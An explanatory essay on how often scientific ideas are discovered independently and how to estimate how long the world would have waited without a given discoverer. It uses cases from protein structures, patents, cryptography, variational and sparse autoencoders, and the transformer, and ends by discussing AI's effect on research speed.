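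Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used archive records rather than memory to identify races in structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals in this field require scientists to deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until the paper appears. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public, so the second team had finished its work before it could see the first team's result.

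They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects (5%). About half of those projects lost. In an earlier draft, which Clancy cites, they reported that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discovery.

In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited a structure on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one a week later. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August, so without Irvine the world would have waited about two months longer. Leiden had collected its experimental data seven months before Irvine and could easily have won.

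This method misses rivals who were further behind. A team that was a year from finishing when the first structure came out doesn't count as part of a race, although it would have made the discovery soon enough to matter. The 5% figure therefore understates how many projects had a rival. The rate may still be higher than in most other fields, since a protein structure has one right answer and most teams use the same technique to find it.

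Structural biologists also overestimate the risk of being beaten by a rival. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them how likely a team was to be beaten between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average guess was 27%, about nine times the risk of roughly 3% found in the archive. In this field, then, scientists' fear of being beaten is weaker evidence that rivals were close than Merton took it to be.

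Two other methods use the text and citations of published papers. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (2020), Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues looked for technical words that more than one paper brought into that field in the same year. According to Clancy, 3,488 new words appeared between 2007 and 2011 and were used again later, and 197 of them (5.6%) came from more than one paper. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more realistic, because some of those papers had the same authors.

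Even the lower figure overstates how often discoveries are repeated, because papers can introduce the same new word without making the same discovery. Painter and colleagues examined five words that recurred every year after they were introduced, and judged 19 of the 22 papers that introduced them to be independent. One of the words was "triglyceride", a type of fat, which five papers introduced in 2009. One of those papers was about the lungs of rats and another was about metabolic disease in Samoans, so if either had never appeared, the other would not have replaced it.

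Michaël Bikard instead searched for pairs of papers that later authors often cite side by side in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, an index of 29.3 million biomedical papers, so fewer than 0.1% of the papers belong to a pair. But his program can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and it has the full text of at least three papers that cite them together. Nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers could have met these conditions. Hill and Stein point out that the method also misses any rival who gave up or whom later authors ignored.

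### Counting patents

Bikard's method works because scientists are willing to credit several teams with one discovery, whereas patent offices, as he notes in INSEAD Knowledge, must choose a single winner. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applications claimed the same invention, the patent office opened an *interference* to decide who had been first. It issued 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

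That rate leaves out anyone who found a rival's patent and gave up before applying. The figure is much higher for rejected applications: of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, about 14% later led an examiner to reject someone else's application as not new. Many of those applicants narrowed their claims and tried again. Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patents completely blocked a later application within about ten years. Some of the blocked applicants may have known about the earlier patent and tried to get a slightly altered copy past the examiner, so the 8% may not all reflect independent invention.

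A change in American patent rules provides some direct evidence of censoring, the loss of second discoveries when the first is published. In 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues, whose study Clancy summarises, found that earlier publication led to 5–15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. Evidently, some inventors had been repeating work they could not have known about, and they stopped once they could read about it.

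Similar patents can also come from people who have talked to each other. *The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) studied the engineers who set technical standards for mobile phones. It used attendance lists from 77 meetings, and the companies involved patented almost everything they invented. Inventors who had been at the same meeting were up to five times as likely to produce similar patents afterwards, although the chance for any pair of patents was still at most 2.3%. The lists don't record who spoke to whom, and people who attend the same meeting may already be working on the same problem. Still, the result is a reason to check whether two similar AI papers share a source before treating them as independent.

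### Why important ideas have more discoverers

All these counts give a paper on a minor protein the same weight as a breakthrough. The rate is much higher for major inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had worked on each. For 105 of them (55%), someone else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked or seriously tried to build one. For 72 (38%), more than one effort succeeded or came close.

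The gap between 55% and 38% reflects the difference between having an idea and showing that it works. Potter counts the transistor as a multiple because Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a similar device in 1926, about two decades before Bell Labs built one. But Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have made a working transistor with the materials of the time. Without Bell Labs, the idea would still have been on record, but his patent would not have given anyone a transistor.

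Potter also set no limit on the time between two efforts. His telegraph entry includes a proposal from 1804, although Samuel Morse didn't begin work until 1832. His figures therefore show how often somebody else was making progress towards the same invention, but not how soon they would have succeeded. He tried to exclude copies, such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, which Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. In many other cases he had to trust historians' judgement that two inventors had worked independently.

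The rate is probably high because promising problems attract more people. Hill and Stein tested this by predicting how many citations each protein's structure would receive, using only what scientists could have known before they started, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations had more teams working on them. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

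The predictions use only earlier information, so publicity from a race cannot have caused the link. Publicity could affect a simpler comparison, because a second paper may draw attention to the first. In that comparison, papers on proteins that several teams had solved averaged 26 citations in five years, against 17 for proteins solved by a single team.

Competition may also lower the quality of the work. Hill and Stein predict in *Race to the Bottom* that scientists will rush the most promising projects, because each extra month of work raises the risk that a rival publishes first. Their data from structural biology support this. If a strong rival had dropped out of a race, the remaining team might have published later but done better work.

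Clancy concludes that the trunk of human knowledge is robust, but the positions of its branches and twigs are not. For PAL and Program of Thoughts, the trunk would be the idea of letting a program do a language model's arithmetic, and one twig would be the PAL team's choice of puzzles. To illustrate the difference, Clancy supposes that an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year and an ordinary one has a 2–3% chance. The chance that nobody rediscovers the idea within 20 years is then 12% for the important one and more than 50% for the ordinary one. Clancy assumed the 10% figure rather than measuring it, so the evidence for a robust trunk is weaker than the calculation may suggest.

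Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter doubts that they are in much danger. His list of inventions includes some of them, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. But he did not calculate a separate rate for those inventions, and he calls the evidence weak. His list also can't include important ideas that everyone has overlooked, a problem he doesn't mention.

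### Searching citations for matching discoveries

Newer studies use software to search a whole field for multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) describes each paper by two lists of numbers, called vectors. The past vector reflects the work the paper built on, and the future vector reflects the work that built on the paper. A program calculates both by following random chains of citations back through the literature and adjusting the numbers until they predict which papers appear close together in a chain.

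If two papers made the same discovery, later researchers should use them in much the same way, so their future vectors, f₁ and f₂, should point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (f₁ · f₂) / (|f₁| |f₂|)

A value of 1 means that the directions are identical, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

The method recovers some famous cases in physics. In November 1974 two teams announced on the same day that they had found a new particle, now called the J/ψ meson. The future vector of each team's paper is closer to the other's than to that of any other paper in the collection. Among 332,518 physics papers, Kim and colleagues found 18,417 such pairs from the same year. These pairs are only candidates for simultaneous discovery, since some paper must always be the closest.

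Kim and colleagues checked the 80 candidate papers with more than 300 citations. In 34, the authors mentioned another team's matching discovery. Another 30 belonged to pairs in which the same authors had split one discovery across two papers. Fewer than half of even the most cited candidates were confirmed multiples, and nobody has checked most of the less-cited ones.

In July 2026, Huang (2026) extended this method to AI in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, using 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. Huang started with every pair of papers from the same year whose future vectors had a similarity of at least 0.9, then removed pairs in several steps.

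| Requirement added at each step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year, similarity of at least 0.9 | 483,809 |
| No authors in common | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers assigned to a topic | 162 |
| Both papers on the same topic | 4 |

Huang's numbers do not support the conclusion that simultaneous discoveries are substantially rarer in AI than in physics. Nearly all the pairs of papers disappear when Huang requires three citations from within ICLR, but two papers can make the same discovery without meeting that requirement. Only 12,831 of the 36,113 papers had even one such citation. The next step removes about half of the remaining pairs, largely because the topic-sorting software left a third of the papers unsorted.

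The original 483,809 pairs were not plausible multiples either. When a paper has few citations, the program has little data to work with, and the paper's future vector can end up close to that of an unrelated paper. One of the two most similar pairs matched a paper on networks with one on a method of statistical regression. Neither the large initial count nor the small final count is an estimate of how often AI researchers make the same discovery.

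A pair passed Huang's separate test if neither paper cited the other and at least a fifth of the ICLR papers citing the less-cited one also cited its partner. Of the 162 pairs, 115 passed, but almost none of these paired two papers on the same topic. Researchers often cite two papers together because they use both, for example a training method and a set of test problems. Even the one same-topic pair that Huang regards as confirmed has this weakness, since its first paper is about the measurements that determine whether a robot can fit an object into a space, and its second provides test tasks for safe robot hands.

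The test can also reject real multiples. The two J/ψ teams cited each other, so their papers would fail it. AI researchers likewise often cite a rival's paper as "concurrent work" when they learn of it before their own is published.

Another problem with Huang's comparison with physics is that Kim and colleagues checked only papers with more than 300 citations, and important work has more rivals. They also didn't calculate what share of all physics papers were multiples, so there is no physics rate to compare with the ICLR figure.

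One of Huang's explanations for the low number is that AI researchers post papers online months before a conference, so a second team can read and cite the first, and what might have been a simultaneous discovery becomes a follow-up. If so, the low number is partly a result of censoring, and rivals may have been just as close as in physics. Another explanation is that papers look alike because they use the same test problems, so some apparent multiples would not be real.

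Limiting the count to ICLR matters most for the four advances, because only ReAct appeared there. The papers on the transformer, RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting all appeared at NeurIPS. PAL and Program of Thoughts, an unusually clear multiple, are also missing, since one appeared at a third conference and the other in a journal. A better count would include papers from every conference, use the dates when they first went online, and have experts judge whether two papers contain the same idea.

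### Communities cut off from each other

Wars and secrecy can stop two groups of researchers from reading each other's work, which removes the problem of censoring.

The First World War split science into two such groups. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in a 2018 study that Clancy describes, found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike each year until the war ended. This suggests that many lines of research depend on who is in contact with whom. However, the war also changed what scientists worked on, and two groups can study increasingly different subjects and still make the same few major discoveries.

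Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for much longer. Borjas and Doran, also cited by Clancy, describe how Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed whole areas of mathematics in Moscow that American mathematicians had studied much less. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

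Yet the arrival of Soviet mathematics did not greatly change how many papers American mathematicians wrote or how often others cited them. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet results may have reached the West during the Cold War, or that Western mathematicians may have found them independently. At least one major result appeared on both sides. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, published a proof that an efficient way to solve one kind of logic puzzle would also solve a huge range of other hard problems efficiently. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, published a similar result in 1973. To find out how typical this was, Clancy proposes taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West and checking how many had an American counterpart.

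Cryptography offers a case with clear dates. Two people exchanging coded messages had always needed to agree on a secret key first. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, based on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to create a shared key over a line others could overhear. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997.

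Researchers outside GCHQ independently found the same things. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had the general idea in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it in 1976, along with Williamson's method, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found Cocks's method in 1977. The outside researchers were therefore about four years behind GCHQ on the general idea and on Cocks's method, which is based on factors, and about two years behind on Williamson's shared-key method. Cocks's method came before Williamson's at GCHQ but after it in public.

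As with Mendel, the first discoverers had little effect on the outside world, so these gaps measure the idea lag directly. The gaps may be shorter than is typical for secret discoveries, because businesses were starting to send data between computers in the 1970s, which gave researchers outside government a new reason to study codes.

Another secret from the same period lasted much longer. By 1974 IBM's researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack a cipher by comparing how it encrypts slightly different messages, and they designed a new American encryption standard to resist it. They kept the technique secret at the US government's request. Nobody published it until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir did in 1990, about 16 years later, even though the standard was public and many cryptographers had been trying to break it.

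## How to estimate a lag from dates

When two teams independently publish the same idea, the gap between their papers is a first estimate of how long the world would have waited without the earlier team. But a single gap depends heavily on luck, and most ideas have no second paper. A simple model of waiting times helps with both problems.

### A constant chance of discovery

Suppose that, for as long as nobody else has found an idea, someone is equally likely to find it in any given week. The *discovery rate*, r, is that chance per unit of time. The probability that nobody else has found the idea after t years is then

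P(still unfound) = exp(−rt)

and the average wait is 1/r. With a rate of 0.5 per year, the average wait is two years, but individual waits vary a lot. There is a 39% chance that someone finds the idea within a year, and a 14% chance that it takes more than four.

Clancy's 20-year figures follow the same curve but use yearly chances instead of a rate. If the chance that someone finds the idea in a given year is p, the chance that it is still unfound after 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰. This gives 67% for a yearly chance of 2%, 54% for 3% and 12% for 10%. The average waits are about 50, 33 and 9.5 years.

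These results depend on how long a scientist is at risk of being beaten. Clancy takes the 2–3% from studies of how often rivals publish first and assumes a project lasts one year. If it lasts two, the yearly chance is halved, and 74–82% of ideas are still undiscovered after 20 years.

For protein structures, the correction goes the other way, because rivals had only a few months to finish before the first structure became public. A 2.9% chance of a rival finishing in four months compounds to about 8.5% a year, which leaves only 17% of structures unsolved after 20 years. Clancy's conclusion that most papers would have no substitute within two decades is therefore less secure than it looks, at least in this field.

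### How many finders chance predicts

The same model predicts how many people will find an idea. If independent discoveries occur at rate r over a period T, the number of finders follows a *Poisson distribution* with mean m = rT:

P(k finders) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price popularised this account in 1963. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, an average of one hand per apple. He compared the result with Merton's collection of multiple discoveries.

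| People who find it | Expected per 1,000 ideas | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 14 |

The match is close except in the last row, even though nobody picks 368 of the apples. If one man had stayed home, there would be a 37% chance that nobody else took his apple. Multiples can therefore be common even when many ideas are never found.

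The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this argument in the late 1970s against the view that the state of knowledge makes discoveries inevitable. If each idea had a 99% chance of being found, the mean number of finders per idea would have to be about 4.6. The most common number would then be four, and triples would outnumber pairs. In Merton's collection, pairs outnumber triples by more than three to one.

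Merton's defenders can answer that publication stopped other people from making the same discovery independently. If five people would have reached an idea, the record may show only two, which makes the mean number of discoverers per idea look too low. The Poisson account therefore does not refute inevitability, but it does mean that a list of multiples cannot prove inevitability.

### Two papers 27 days apart

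The *variational autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to generate new data, such as images of faces. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses each image into a few numbers, and the other half rebuilds the image from them. The encoder gives an average μ and a spread σ for each number, and the program then picks a value at random. This caused a difficulty, because training works by calculating how a small change to each parameter would affect the result, and a random pick interrupts that calculation. The solution was to draw the random part, ε, separately:

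z = μ + σ × ε

The value z is still random, but it now changes smoothly with μ and σ, so ordinary training works.

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted this method in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, at DeepMind, posted the same method 27 days later, on 16 January 2014, in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. Kingma and Welling wrote in a later version of their paper that the DeepMind team had worked independently.

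If the average wait is m days, the chance of a gap of 27 days or less is 1 − exp(−27/m). A 95% interval leaves out the values of m that would make the actual gap surprisingly short or surprisingly long:

1. For the upper limit, we raise m until a gap this short has only a 2.5% chance. Then 27/m = −ln(0.975) = 0.0253, so m is 1,066 days, or 2.9 years.
2. For the lower limit, we reduce m until a gap this long has only a 2.5% chance. Then 27/m = −ln(0.025) = 3.69, so m is about 7 days.

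A single gap of 27 days is thus compatible with an average wait of anywhere from a week to almost three years. This uncertainty matters little if we remove only the Amsterdam team, because the DeepMind paper was nearly ready, but it makes it very hard to estimate when a third team would have succeeded without either of them.

### Adding a second pair

The sparse-autoencoder papers of autumn 2023 provide another gap. Researchers who try to understand neural networks often find that one neuron responds to unrelated things. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activity of a group of neurons, x, as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time:

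x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the pattern of neural activity that represents feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Ideally, each feature has one meaning that people can recognise.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023), which describes this method, appeared on 15 September. Anthropic's version, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), followed 19 days later, on 4 October.

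If both pairs come from the same discovery rate, the best estimate of the average wait, m, is (27 + 19)/2 = 23 days. For n gaps that add up to S, 2S/m follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. With two gaps, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.484 and 11.14, so the 95% confidence interval for m runs from 92/11.14 to 92/0.484, or about 8 days to 6 months.

The extra pair makes the interval look much more precise, but using it assumes that the teams had equal discovery rates. That assumption is doubtful because the teams worked ten years apart on different problems.

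The choice of dates is also doubtful. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had described sparse autoencoders for this purpose in an interim report in December 2022, and Sharkey later became a coauthor of Cunningham's paper. If we date the idea from that report, the gap before Anthropic's paper is nearly ten months, and the average over both pairs rises from 23 days to about five months. The 19-day gap is better evidence of how soon someone else would have demonstrated the idea convincingly.

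### Errors that make the wait look too short or too long

Selection is probably the largest source of error in this example. Both pairs are well known, and were chosen, because their papers appeared so close together. To correct for this, we have to include similar ideas that had no second discoverer, add up the time we watched each idea for a second discovery, and divide that total by the number of second discoveries.

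Suppose eight other ideas each went 60 days without a second discovery before likely rivals read about them. Adding those days to the 46 from the two successful pairs gives 46 + 8 × 60 = 526 days for two second discoveries, or an average wait of about nine months. The eight ideas are hypothetical, but the calculation shows how misleading it can be to look only at successful pairs, which average 23 days.

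| Evidence used | Estimated average wait | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Variational-autoencoder papers | 27 days | 7 days to 2.9 years |
| Both pairs | 23 days | 8 days to 6 months |
| Both pairs, with sparse autoencoders dated from 2022 | 5 months | 2 months to 3.6 years |
| Both original pairs and eight invented singletons | 9 months | Roughly 3 months to 6 years |

Censoring has the opposite effect. Rivals stopped looking for each of the eight singletons after 60 days. If we had counted ten years for each instead, the estimated wait would have been 40 years.

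When two teams built on the same earlier work, the gap between their dates understates how long the idea would have waited without both that work and the originators. Anthropic's earlier paper on how networks store more features than they have neurons had already suggested the general approach behind sparse autoencoders. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues describe the other work on sparse autoencoders as independent, but also as a response to that paper. Removing only their team would have delayed the method little, whereas removing all of Anthropic's earlier research might have delayed it by a year or more. The variational-autoencoder teams were not entirely separate either. Kingma and Welling cite a related DeepMind paper from October 2013 co-written by Daan Wierstra, who also worked on the rival paper.

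Loose matching also makes the wait look too short. *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks* (Mnih and Gregor, 2014) described another DeepMind method within weeks of the other two papers. It too trained a generating network together with a network that infers the hidden values. But its hidden values are either on or off, and the formula z = μ + σ × ε does not work for such values, so Mnih and Gregor needed a different solution. Their paper makes three discoveries in about six weeks only if the idea is defined as training the two networks together. Matching too strictly makes the wait look too long, because it excludes substitutes that would have served just as well.

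Hindsight makes old work look closer to a discovery than it was. The wake-sleep algorithm of 1995, like the variational autoencoder 18 years later, paired a generating network with one that inferred hidden values. But wake-sleep trained the two networks towards different goals, and the variational autoencoder learned faster and reached a better result in all of Kingma and Welling's comparisons. The 18-year gap may also be evidence for a long wait, since the experiments needed little computing power. Processing a million training examples took 20 to 40 minutes on an ordinary processor. A closer precursor, a 2013 paper by Tim Salimans and David Knowles, handled randomness in a similar way, which suggests that the last step became easier shortly before the two teams took it.

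Finally, a rival who sees the first paper may rush to publish. According to Clancy, Hill and Stein found that beaten teams usually still published but received about 20% fewer citations, and lost more citations when the gap was longer. A team that would have spent another three months on experiments therefore has a good reason to post what it has. The gap then understates the demonstration lag, although the team did have the idea by that date.

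### Why the rate changes

The discovery rate is the sum of the rates of everyone looking, so it depends on their ability as well as their number. Suppose a leading laboratory has a rate of 0.4 per year and six others have 0.05 each. Together they would make the discovery in 1.4 years on average. Without the leader, the average wait would be 3.3 years, much longer than we would estimate by only counting the remaining laboratories.

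The rate can also rise before anyone finds the idea. If it stays at 0.05 per year, the chance that someone has found the idea passes 50% after about 14 years. If it starts at 0.05 and doubles every year, because researchers are entering the field and computing is getting cheaper, the chance passes 50% after only 3.4 years. The rate may instead fall if researchers settle on a different method and stop looking.

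Some ideas have a low rate of discovery until a few companies can train large enough models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that activates only part of a network at a time. It makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A university group could try the design in the smaller run, see a gain of 10% and drop it.

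An average rate also hides differences between ideas. Suppose half of them have a 20% chance of being found each year and half have a 1% chance. The average in the first year is 10.5%, and if every idea had that chance each year, 11% would remain unfound after 20 years. The true figure is 41%, because rivals quickly find the easy ideas and most of the hard ones remain.

### Whether old lags still apply when AI does research

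AI systems now help find new methods, which should raise the discovery rate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms account for much of the recent growth in what models can do, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. If new algorithms are arriving faster, a lag measured in 2017 may overestimate the lag for a similar idea today.

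The most dramatic figure comes from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models. The paper analysed 13 OpenAI models released since 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

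Dividing every old lag by seven would be a mistake, because loss can also fall when a company spends more on training or finally uses ideas it already had. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw attributes the fall to OpenAI fixing long-standing problems with pretraining, applying two years of accumulated human research at once and then training larger models. This explanation is plausible, and it would produce a sudden improvement without any increase in the discovery rate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It is therefore a poor guide to how fast researchers find ideas like RLHF, and it does not measure new ways of prompting a model or running it as an agent.

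Evidence from inside Anthropic is more directly relevant to research speed. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in the company's research, according to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic would also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

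Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI has the same effect as quadrupling the number of researchers but computing stays the same, progress is 2.1 times as fast. If computing also quadruples, progress is four times as fast. In the first case, a one-year lag would shrink to under six months, assuming the discovery rate rises in proportion to overall progress.

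*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread begun in 2024, also finds a change of about this size. On a general index of model capabilities, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. The blogger suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes. OpenAI's came before AI agents could help much with research. For a new idea in late 2026, halving the historical lag seems a reasonable starting point, but the evidence supports only a rough adjustment.

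The adjustment also depends on who has the AI. Everyone's discovery rate rises if all laboratories can use equally good models, but if the originators have a much better private model, their rivals may need almost as long as before.

Help from AI limits the very long lags but doesn't change the short ones of 2014 to 2022, because rivals in those years would have had to work without today's systems. Suppose an idea from 2014 had a discovery rate of 0.025 per year, which gives an average wait of 40 years. If AI raised the rate tenfold from 2026, the average would fall to about 13 years. Anyone who estimates that a person brought an AI idea forward by several decades now has to explain why AI systems doing research would have missed it too.

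### A checklist for reading a case history

1. Decide whom to remove (a person, a team or a company) and whether the lag concerns the idea, its demonstration or its wide use.
2. Write down what a second discovery must contain before looking for one.
3. Use the earliest dated draft, code or preprint from each team, since conference dates can be months late.
4. Find out what the second team had read or heard, how far it had got by then, and whether it hurried afterwards.
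5. Look for people who dropped a similar project when the first paper appeared.
6. List the teams that could have done the work, including the models and computing power they had, and ask how many were actually trying.
7. Check how long the necessary parts had been available. If capable people had left them unused for years, a short gap at the end may be partly luck.
8. Give a range for the lag, and say which of the remaining errors would make it longer or shorter.

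## The transformer

The transformer combines an operation called attention with several other parts. At least two teams independently arrived at attention in 2014, within seven weeks of each other. Eight researchers published the complete design in June 2017, and no other team is known to have arrived at it independently.

### How attention works

Neural translation programs of the early 2010s relied on *recurrent* networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. After each word xₜ, the network updates a list of numbers called its hidden state:

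hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

One recurrent network, the encoder, read the original sentence, and another, the decoder, wrote the translation from the encoder's final state. That state was a list of numbers of the same length whether the sentence had five words or 50. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was why such programs translated long sentences badly. Their encoder kept a separate list of numbers for every word, and the decoder took a weighted average of those lists before writing each new word. A small network, trained with the rest, set the weights.

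In one test sentence, the program translated "the man" as "l'homme". The French form of "the" depends on the word after it, and the program gave weight to both English words. On the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human translations, attention raised a recurrent translator's score from 17.8 to 26.8. Longer training raised it to 28.5, but Moses, a conventional program without a neural network, scored 33.3. The new program did slightly better than Moses on sentences that contained only words in its vocabulary.

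The transformer calculates the weights in a simpler way. For each word, the network produces three lists of numbers, or vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the program compares its query with the key of every word, then uses the results to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. To score a query against a key, the program multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For each score s, it divides exp(s) by the sum of exp(s) over all the words.

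This example uses the sentence "Ana hurt herself", with invented queries and keys of four numbers each, so √dₖ = 2. The query for "herself" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 4) |

The new vector for "herself" is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (2, 4), or about (7.1, 1.9). Most of it comes from "Ana", the person the word refers to. In a real network, training finds numbers that produce useful weights.

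Dividing by √dₖ stops the scores from growing with the length of the keys. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with variance 1, their score before division has variance dₖ. The 2017 design used keys with 64 entries, so a typical score without the division would be about 8 or −8. Softmax would then give nearly all the weight to one word, and small changes to the parameters would hardly affect the result, which would make training very slow.

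### What the 2017 design added

A recurrent network cannot calculate its state at the third word until it has the state at the second. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the calculations that adjust the parameters are also sequential, so training time grows with the length of the text however many processors are available. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed recurrence altogether. In their design, the words of a sentence attend to one another, as in the example with Ana. This *self-attention* does not need the previous word's result from the same layer, so a chip can update all the words in a layer at once.

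During training, a transformer already has the correct output, so it can learn to predict every token at once. To prevent it from copying the answer, the design sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The advantage applies only to training, because a transformer still has to write new text one token at a time.

Self-attention also connects any two words in a single step, whereas information in a recurrent network has to pass through every word in between. But self-attention has to compare every word with every other. For n words and vectors of length d, the arithmetic grows as n² × d in a self-attention layer and as n × d² in a recurrent layer. With 50 words and vectors of length 512, self-attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as recurrence, but with 5,000 words it needs about ten times as much.

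A single weighted average can blur different kinds of relationship, such as which noun a pronoun refers to and which verb an adverb modifies. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight smaller attention operations, or *heads*, side by side in each layer. Each head uses 64 numbers per word instead of 512, so the eight together take about as much computation as one large head.

Attention by itself ignores word order and would treat "Ana hurt Ben" and "Ben hurt Ana" as the same collection of words. The transformer solves this by adding a different pattern of numbers to the vector at each position:

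PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

Here pos is the word's position, and 2i and 2i+1 index entries in the vector. The team also tried letting the network learn the position vectors, and this worked about equally well, so another team would not have needed to think of the sines and cosines.

The larger of the team's two models scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best, after training for three and a half days on one machine with eight chips.

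"Attention Is All You Need" has an unusually detailed note on who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaling by √dₖ, the multiple heads and the position encodings. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first working models, and the other four improved the design and wrote much of the code. Removing Uszkoreit before the project began might therefore have delayed the design much more than removing one of the people who joined later. But the note describes only what each person did, and without Uszkoreit a colleague might have made the same proposal a few months later.

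### Attention as a multiple

Bahdanau and colleagues put their paper online on 1 September 2014. On 20 October, *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) described a network that could read from and write to a separate memory. To read, it compared a key with the contents of each memory slot, used softmax to turn the similarities into weights, and took a weighted average. Bahdanau and colleagues had used the same operation for a different purpose.

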